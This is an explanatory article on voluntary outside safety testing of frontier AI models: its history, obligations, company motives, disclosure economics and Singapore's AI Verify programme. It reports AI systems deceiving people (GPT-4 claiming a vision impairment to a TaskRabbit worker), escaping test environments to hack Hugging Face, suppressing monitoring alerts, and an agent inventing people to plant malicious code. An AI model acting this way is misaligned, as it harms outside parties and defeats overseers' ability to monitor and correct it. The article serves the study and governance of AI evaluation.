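# Voluntary external safety evaluation of AI systems by the companies that build them

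## What outside safety testing is and how it began

External safety evaluation is the testing or review of an AI system by people who do not work for the company that built it. The evaluators may be government institutes, non-profit groups, commercial firms or, occasionally, a rival laboratory. Since about 2022, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have let outsiders examine their systems, often before public release and mostly without being legally required to.

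GPT-4 is an early case of outside safety testing. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and, before releasing it in March 2023, gave several versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose staff wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself onto new servers and acquire money and computing power on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. In one trial, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The TaskRabbit worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied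 that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent back the solution.

ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. OpenAI reported alongside this finding that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes, who led the team at ARC, said that staff made up for the lack of fine-tuning by picking the most promising of several outputs and correcting certain mistakes by hand, to estimate what a fine-tuned model might manage. A person also acted as the model's web browser, because the team had no good way of giving it access to the internet. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do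 its own fine-tuning, but released GPT-4 without either step.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained network. Users interact with a system, which is the model together with the use policies, access controls and monitoring around it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds, inside or outside the model, to prevent misuse. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, testers asked how to kill the most people with one dollar. An early version with few safeguards began to list ways, and the launch version declined. An evaluator who gets only the launch version therefore measures the combined effect of the model's abilities and its safeguards. To learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed, the evaluator needs a version without them.

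Evaluation is the broadest term for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, systems, or the organisations that run them. Much of this work is routine. For example, OpenAI built in-house tests that gave GPT-4 prompts designed to draw out hate speech or advice on self-harm, and used automatic classifiers and human readers to measure how often the model produced such content. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which testers take an adversary's point of view and look for flaws that nobody had listed in advance.

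An audit is stricter than a red-team exercise. It checks a company's systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a formal conclusion that other people can rely on, while a red-team exercise needs no such criteria and may produce only a list of problems. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing of frontier developers, in their full sense of the term, did not yet exist. However, they counted a review of an Anthropic risk report by the non-profit evaluator METR among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

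A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card is a report that the developer writes and publishes with a model, including the results of its safety tests. Readers often learn of outside testing only through the system card, and Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms or don't name them.

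### First, second and third parties

In first-party review, the developer checks its own work. Most of the in-house tests of GPT-4 were first-party, and the practice remains the norm. Kumari reported in late 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still happens inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In-house staff can test a model throughout its development and fix weaknesses before anyone outside the company uses it. But the company is also racing to release the model, and Brundage and colleagues write that this can pressure a safety team to narrow its scope or sign off early.

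In second-party review, the developer hires outside experts to review its system. OpenAI contracted cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help an attacker discover and exploit software flaws. They reported that it could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its working memory, but was poor at building exploits for them. The experts brought knowledge that OpenAI may have lacked, but OpenAI was their client and had chosen the question.

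Third-party review comes from a body that stands apart from the developer and forms its own judgement. One example is the joint test that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The two institutes gave an overview of their tests and findings in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*; NIST is the US standards agency. (Both institutes changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

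External evaluators include both hired experts and independent institutes, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The term "third party" therefore does not show how independent an evaluator is. ARC investigated its own questions about GPT-4, yet OpenAI counted it among its expert red-teamers, and AI companies gave the team free computing credits for its research. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators generally depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

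### How voluntary is voluntary?

Developers accept outside testing under different degrees of obligation. The obligation is weakest when a company privately invites an evaluator, as OpenAI did when ARC tested GPT-4. OpenAI chose the evaluator, decided which versions to share and could have declined to repeat the exercise. A company that makes a public pledge also risks its reputation, because outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did.

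A signed agreement goes further by putting the access in writing, but the developer faces no penalty for withdrawing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US government in 2024. OpenAI's later contracts with four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, appear to be the same type. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they cover source code, training data and, for some evaluators, unreleased models. OpenAI presented these contracts partly as a way of honouring an earlier pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

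A customer, insurer or government purchaser may also require an independent test before dealing with a developer, which can then decline only if it is willing to lose the business. Other industries have long worked this way. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, to certify their products because buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. For frontier AI, this is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules.

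The last arrangement is a legal duty to be tested, which a company cannot refuse without breaking the law. Some AI safety laws require disclosure but not testing. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027, and from then on to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the state has also set up its own testing programme, but its scientists can study only what companies make public, and the act does not give them access to unreleased models.

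So far, nearly all outside testing of frontier models before release has relied on invitations, pledges and agreements without penalties. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, usually under confidential contracts drawn up case by case. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House completed a scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that this scheme was also voluntary.

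A stronger obligation affects whether a developer can stop outside testing, but it does not necessarily make the testing deeper. ARC got access to an unreleased model as a private favour, while New York's scientists cannot count on such access even under a statute.

### From invitations to pledges, 2022 to 2024

ARC was one of many outside testers. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually enlisted more than 50, in fields from nuclear risk to education and healthcare. OpenAI chose both the people and the fields, and it admitted that its selection was skewed towards people with academic or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought its choices had probably favoured the risks that already worried academics and AI firms.

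Barnes's team at ARC also tested Claude, a model built by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. The team later built four agents by combining GPT-4 and Claude with tools for acting in the world, because it believed that short question-and-answer tests reveal little about dangerous abilities. Barnes wanted these checks to happen earlier. She argued that a company should have to pass a safety evaluation before it builds a much larger model, because use inside the laboratory or by a few early customers could be almost as risky as a general release.

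The team then became a separate organisation, METR, which has said that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, although some writers cite the GPT-4 test as the first independent audit of a frontier model. METR has described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It explains that its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. It adds that there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release, and that the team lacked the access a proper evaluation requires.

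In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments, including outside testing, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* quotes the White House summary, which described security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists the commitments in more detail. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself, which ARC had been testing for. They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, leaving out anything that would be dangerous to disclose.

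The phrase "within scope" limited the promise to models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a developer whose new model only matched the leading ones had not promised any external red-teaming of it. The companies did not say who the outside testers would be, what they would see or how long they would have, and the developers would write the reports themselves. The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them in force until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

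At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that frontier models are externally evaluated, both before and after release, especially for capabilities that bear on national security and public safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records this outcome from a session attended by ten governments, the European Union, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government presented the governments' role as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge whether their models are safe.

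The companies committed to little at Bletchley. They joined in recognising the importance of working with governments on testing, but in the statement no developer promised a particular model to a particular institute, and any testing was to follow each country's existing law. A more concrete result was the launch of Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a public body with the job of testing frontier models. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024, though it still had to ask companies for access to them.

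The next round of pledges came at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The pledge went well beyond that of July 2023. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risks below those thresholds.

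The wording on outside testing is softer. The signatories affirmed external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. But the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, calls only for their risk assessments to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and gives independent evaluators and home governments as examples of who might carry them out. Another paragraph has each company explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance with its own framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy that paragraph by saying so.

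## Why companies agree to be tested, and why some refuse

By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, although no law required it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Companies state some of their reasons openly. Others must be inferred from what companies do and when, and these are less certain because the same conduct often fits several explanations.

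### Reasons that companies give

Some tests need knowledge that developers don't have. A company can hire biologists and hackers, but governments classify much of what they know about building weapons and attacking networks. Without it, a company may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government may take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, or none. This suggests they want more than good publicity, since those versions are the most likely to produce alarming results.

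Anthropic has also looked for expertise outside government. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August 2026 risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Developers also want a check on their own mistakes. When OpenAI admitted four private evaluators in November 2026, it said it hoped they would "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", ITPro reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a narrower use, in which outsiders help confirm that a developer's in-house tests measure a model's abilities and risks well. Brundage and colleagues add that members of a close team tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, while an outsider is under less pressure to go along.

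There is some evidence that these checks work. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences because of their findings. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a review after launch can still find problems, but comes too late to change the safeguards a model launches with. Outside review can also improve risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, then updated its review to cover changes it expected in the public version, so Anthropic was still revising its argument after an outsider had examined it.

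Even a rival can find problems that a company's own staff missed or played down. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. Both had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the exercise was meant to help alignment testing mature, and OpenAI said it showed that competitors could work together on such problems.

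Public accountability is the other reason that both companies give. OpenAI said that public reports by independent assessors "can give people a clearer view" of how developers manage risk. Anthropic's version, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* sets out, is that it wants to answer to outsiders without publishing everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is a trade secret. It compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators send examiners to a bank, whereas Anthropic picks its own. (Firms that build ordinary AI products may have a further aim, which is to learn what their ethics principles require in practice.)

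### Reasons that their conduct suggests

Testing may help companies win customers and investors. Brundage and colleagues argue that it can reassure businesses and public agencies that hesitate to adopt AI, and help a product stand out when several companies bid for a contract. It could also give insurers the data they need to price AI risks, which some now refuse to cover. These benefits are mostly predictions, since few buyers yet demand an independent test. The financial motive may grow as developers seek valuations of a trillion dollars or more in possible stock market listings, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A listing gives a company a reason to show investors that it has its risks under control, but also a reason to withhold bad findings from them.

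Companies probably also agree to testing to maintain good relations with government. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, when CAISI announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement. The agreement kept Anthropic working with one part of the government while it was in conflict with another. But this cannot be Anthropic's only reason, because its partnership with CAISI dates from 2024, well before the dispute.

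Companies may also hope to shape regulation or delay it. CAISI announced the May agreements one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. Such agreements take longer than a day to negotiate, so the reports did not cause them, but the companies may have known earlier what officials were considering. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access and disclosure as "soft law" that affects how much later rules can realistically demand. If they are right, companies that take part now are helping to set the starting point for regulators.

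When OpenAI announced its November agreements, it referred to the White House accord. ITPro read this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. OpenAI's wording falls short of that, because it leaves open why the company signed the accord.

Legal protection is a harder motive to document. Brundage and colleagues argue that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with frontier AI, so an independent review could help a company show that it took care. OpenAI has already used outside reports to defend itself in public. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. An OpenAI spokesman responded by listing what the company had done since, including publishing detailed technical and independent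 reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What testing costs a company

Developers worry most visibly about leaks. Evaluators may work for several companies, and people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. The proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic has withheld its model architecture even from METR, the evaluator it trusts with the most access. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with testing because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. One person with knowledge of past dealings said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

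Testing also takes time, which matters to a company racing to launch. Brundage and colleagues expect more rigorous audits to be slower and more expensive, because auditors verify more for themselves. They warn that if only careful developers accept the delay and expense, they will lose ground to less cautious ones that make similar safety claims for less money.

External evaluation takes time from the staff a developer can least spare. For its 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Having staff watch the evaluators work would take even more of their time.

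The findings may embarrass the company. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer's side rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, but the test had put people outside it in danger. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, and it said that the set-up did not reflect commercial use. Ticong reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

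Companies also risk having their documents used against them in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and constant oversight with warning signs that the company allegedly ignored or missed. Some of the state's material came from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general also cited OpenAI's published report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. No court has ruled on the allegations.

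These were OpenAI's own disclosures, but an evaluator's report could serve the same purpose, because it shows when a company learned of a problem. The report helps the company's defence if it then fixes the problem, and helps to prove that it knew if it does not. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's complaint that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major developer has identified. If other developers conclude that the most open company gets sued first, they will have a reason to commission fewer reports or write down less.

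### Two refusals in September 2026

Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic declined.

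The refusal came only weeks after UK AISI's report on Mythos 5, so embarrassment is one possible explanation. American policy is another. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited that model to US organisations too, so the customer restriction alone does not explain the change.

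Later that month, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". That might also explain the case of Mythos 5.1, but the British government said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

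*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration has since reversed its request. A developer may therefore be willing to let an evaluator test its systems but still decline because its own government objects.

### The economics of voluntary disclosure

Economists have a standard account of when sellers voluntarily reveal the quality of their products. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Both assumed that a seller knows its product's quality and can prove it, and that buyers know this. Buyers then treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality.

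Suppose three developers have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer has which, and they pay each developer the score they expect it to have. If nobody discloses, every developer receives the average, 60. If testing is free, the developer with 90 takes a test and publishes the result, so that it receives 90 instead of 60. Buyers now know that the two silent developers have 60 and 30, so they pay each of them 45. The developer with 60 does better by publishing too, and buyers can then work out that the last one has 30. Economists call this process unravelling, and it reveals every score without a law requiring disclosure.

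Unravelling can stop halfway if disclosure is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983. Suppose a test costs 20. The best developer still takes it, because it keeps 70, more than the average of 60 it would get if all three developers stayed silent. The middle developer would keep only 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't take the test, and neither does the worst developer. Buyers learn which developer is best but cannot tell the other two apart, so they pay each of them 45, which is 15 less than the middle developer's score and 15 more than the worst developer's.

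In this model, a refusal to be tested is a weak sign of danger, because mediocre and bad developers both refuse. If the test cost less than 15, the middle developer would take it too. If it cost more than 30, even the best developer would be left with less than the average of 60, so it would also refuse. A real developer has to weigh leaks, delay, staff time and legal risk as well as any fee. Secure ways of sharing information could therefore lead more developers to agree to testing, even if none of them became more interested in safety.

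### What the model leaves out

Buyers in the model pay for safety that they value, and they may care little about harm to other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not the customer for the experimental models that attacked it in July. If testing the middle developer led to repairs that spared outsiders harm worth 50, the test would be worth its cost of 20 to society as a whole. But the developer would still compare 40 with 45 and stay silent. A market can therefore produce too little testing for risks such as biological weapons and hacking, even when buyers are well informed.

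The model also assumes buyers know that a silent developer has a result to hide. In 1985, Ronald Dye examined what happens when they do not. If testing is free, but each of the three developers has an even chance of having been tested and buyers cannot tell which ones were, buyers will pay a silent developer 52.5, because it may have no result to publish. A developer that privately learns that it scored 30 gains 22.5 by hiding the result.

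Developers have some room to soften or withhold negative findings. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld such findings. Government testing can be just as opaque. When NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, it did not list the results.

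Public incidents can also change whether a company agrees to be tested. If an accident makes buyers more suspicious and lowers the price they will pay for an untested system from 45 to 35, the middle developer will take the test, even though its score and the cost of the test have not changed. Something similar may have happened in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that within two months of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to admit independent evaluators and OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised similar access. Politicians also applied pressure, and they can impose penalties that the model does not include. But incidents can also reduce testing, as when Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations.

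### The charge of safety-washing

Critics use the term safety-washing for testing that improves a company's image more than its safety. They have some grounds for suspicion, as Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In September 2026, both companies endorsed evaluators' editorial freedom, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with decided what to publish. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

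Some people doubt the independence even of evaluators that take no money from developers. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking that evaluators inside AI companies be "meaningfully independent". The public may also read too much into a well-known evaluator's name, which is why METR has denied that it ever audited GPT-4 or Claude.

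Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that a test can be informative whatever the company's motive for agreeing to it. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model passes a certain outside test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. A published pass should raise the reader's estimate that the model is safe from 50% to 75%, even if the company only wanted good publicity. Now suppose the company arranges three such tests in private, with independent results, and publishes only a pass. An unsafe model will pass at least one test about 66% of the time, and a safe model almost always will. A reader who knows about this practice should raise the estimate to only about 60%.

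The charge is therefore much weaker when the evaluator can publish a bad result than when the company can suppress it. UK AISI's report on Mythos 5 is hard to describe as publicity for Anthropic. The institute also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. It had expected its most advanced cyber test to remain useful for months, but the model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that the public version had stronger safeguards against high-risk requests. UK AISI published the result about two weeks after the release, so the public could not consider it beforehand. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by warning organisations that any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and urging them to disconnect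 systems that did not need the internet.

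## Testing as a way to find out what ethics principles mean

Many companies that use AI have adopted principles such as fairness, transparency and robustness, but an engineer cannot tell from these words what to measure. A bank that promises fair lending could compare how often its model approves men and women, or how often it refuses men and women who would have repaid. It could also check whether two applicants who differ only in sex get the same answer. All of these are reasonable readings of "fair", and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Some companies join testing programmes partly to learn which readings they can measure.

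Singapore has built the best-documented programme of this kind. In May 2022, two of its government bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched AI Verify, which combines a checklist with testing software. A World Economic Forum article (2023) described the problem as how companies can demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable way", and called voluntary self-assessment a start. IMDA released the software as open source in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, extended the checklist to generative AI in May 2025.

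### What AI Verify checks

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth together with societal and environmental well-being. It divides each principle into outcomes and, for each outcome, gives a process the company should carry out and the evidence that would show it has done so. Under transparency, for example, one process is to write an in-house policy on what to tell consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. For each process, the company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation.

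Only some principles have technical tests, in which software measures how the model behaves. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original toolkit tests fairness, explainability and robustness in traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to the model's predictions. The fairness test compares error rates across groups. The foundation offers a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for applications built on large language models (LLMs). It runs red-teaming and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). One sample question is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken.

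Companies test transparency through process checks, which use documents and correspondence as evidence. Most data governance checks work the same way, and accountability checks also rely heavily on documents such as the company's AI policy. A company can therefore complete a transparency check by producing a policy that no customer understands. One check for generative AI comes closer to measurement because it includes a suggestion to interview or observe users to find out what they misunderstand about the system. The number of checks for a principle is a poor guide to how well it can be measured. The AI Verify Foundation's online checklist has 15 checks on transparency and one on explainability, but of the two, only explainability has a technical test.

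A company can run AI Verify itself or hire an outside firm to do it, and only the second counts as external evaluation. The OECD reports that the first version ran on the company's own computers so that the company kept control of its model and data. The software produces reports for developers, managers and business partners, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot*. The company also sets some of the standards it has to meet. For reproducibility, it checks whether repeated outputs fall within limits it has chosen. For generative AI, people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores on harmful content are acceptable.

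IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners* gives some idea of what the first companies wanted. Piyush Gupta, chief executive of the bank DBS, welcomed the move from high-level principles to frameworks and toolkits. Nina Alag Suri, the founder of X0PA.AI, said the work let her company see how others tested their AI governance and borrow their best practices. Singapore's Land Transport Authority, which had only begun to explore AI, wanted clear guidelines. It had tried an early version with NCS, an IT company that hoped such testing would build trust among its clients.

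These statements accompanied the launch, so they are better evidence of what companies hoped for than of what they learned. Singapore Airlines said it had gained insights but did not say what they were. None of the companies described a test one of its systems had failed or a change it had made as a result.

### When two measures of fairness disagree

AI Verify lets the company choose its own measure of fairness for a traditional model. The framework lists ten options for models that sort people into categories, and calls for the company to document how it chose. The choice matters because the same model can be fair by one sensible measure and unfair by another.

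Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants are creditworthy, meaning that they would repay a loan. In group B, 40 are. The model approves exactly these 120 applicants, so both groups have a true positive rate (the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves) of 100%. But the model approves 80% of all applicants in group A and 40% in group B.

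The impact ratio, a common way to express that gap, divides one group's rate by that of the highest-scoring group. Here it is 40 divided by 80, or 0.5. Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, a page on the company's hiring software, cites a 1978 US federal guideline that uses 0.8 as the threshold for concern. If the bank applied that threshold to lending, even a model that made no mistakes would fall far below it.

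The bank could close the gap by approving the same number of people from each group, but it would then have to make mistakes on purpose. The table compares the original model with two ways of doing this.

| Decision rule | Approved in A and B | Creditworthy people approved in A and B | Other people approved in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly the creditworthy | 80 and 40 | 80 of 80 and 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 and 0 of 60 |
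| Approve 60 from each group | 60 and 60 | 60 of 80 and 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 and 20 of 60 |
| Approve 80 from each group | 80 and 80 | 80 of 80 and 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 and 40 of 60 |

If the bank approves 60 people from each group, it turns away 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 20 in group B who will not. If it approves 80 from each group, every qualified applicant gets a loan and the approval rates match, but an unqualified applicant has a two-in-three chance of a loan in group B and no chance in group A.

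A more accurate model would not remove the conflict. Suppose that in both groups a model approves a share *T* of creditworthy applicants and a share *F* of the others. The approval rate is 0.8*T* + 0.2*F* in group A and 0.4*T* + 0.6*F* in group B, so the gap is 0.4(*T* − *F*). The gap disappears only when *T* equals *F*, and such a model is useless to the bank because it is as likely to approve someone who will default as someone who will repay.

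The case for equal true positive rates is that the bank should judge people by their ability to repay, and that a loan someone cannot repay may harm the borrower as well as the bank. The case for equal approval rates is strongest when the bank has reason to distrust its records. If lenders refused people in group B for decades, fewer people in that group will have the credit history that makes someone look creditworthy. AI Verify's fairness test compares predictions with the recorded "ground truth", so it carries over any bias in the records. The test cannot show which argument is right, but the bank has to choose a measure before running it. Customers and regulators can then dispute that choice rather than argue about what "fair" means.

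The framework is less demanding for generative AI here. It includes checks that a company has chosen a fairness measure, named the groups it will compare and, where feasible, consulted affected communities, but these apply only to traditional AI. For a generative system, the company runs benchmarks and red-teaming to look for harmful output.

### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot found

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a programme that required outsiders to do the testing. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), it brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. About half of the 33 were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, France and Taiwan. The testers examined whole applications, not just the language models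 inside them.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outside users. They included a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, a chatbot at Changi Airport, an assistant for anti-money-laundering work and a tool that screens job candidates.

Each organisation decided which risks mattered most. In the foundation's tally, inaccuracy appears for 15 applications, breaches of regulations or internal rules for nine, unsafe content for nine, unfair bias for five, and inadequate transparency to users for one. Most organisations evidently wanted to know whether their system worked and obeyed existing rules. Those priorities may be sensible for an internal tool that summarises documents, but a company learns nothing from testing about the principles it leaves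 out.

Even accuracy needed a definition. Testers often use a measure called faithfulness to compare an AI's answer with its source material. The foundation warns that some versions measure whether the source supports the answer, and others only whether the source contradicts it. If a medical report does not mention smoking and the AI's summary says that the patient does not smoke, the summary fails the first version and passes the second. A standard score for summaries may also give every claim equal weight, even though leaving the number of polyps out of a colonoscopy summary could make it useless to a doctor.

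The meaning of robustness was no clearer, and testers measured it in different ways. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the bank Standard Chartered measured whether its email generator produced similar drafts from the same inputs. The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries for the anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values and errors. A system could give consistent outputs on clean inputs and still fail when the inputs contained errors or gaps.

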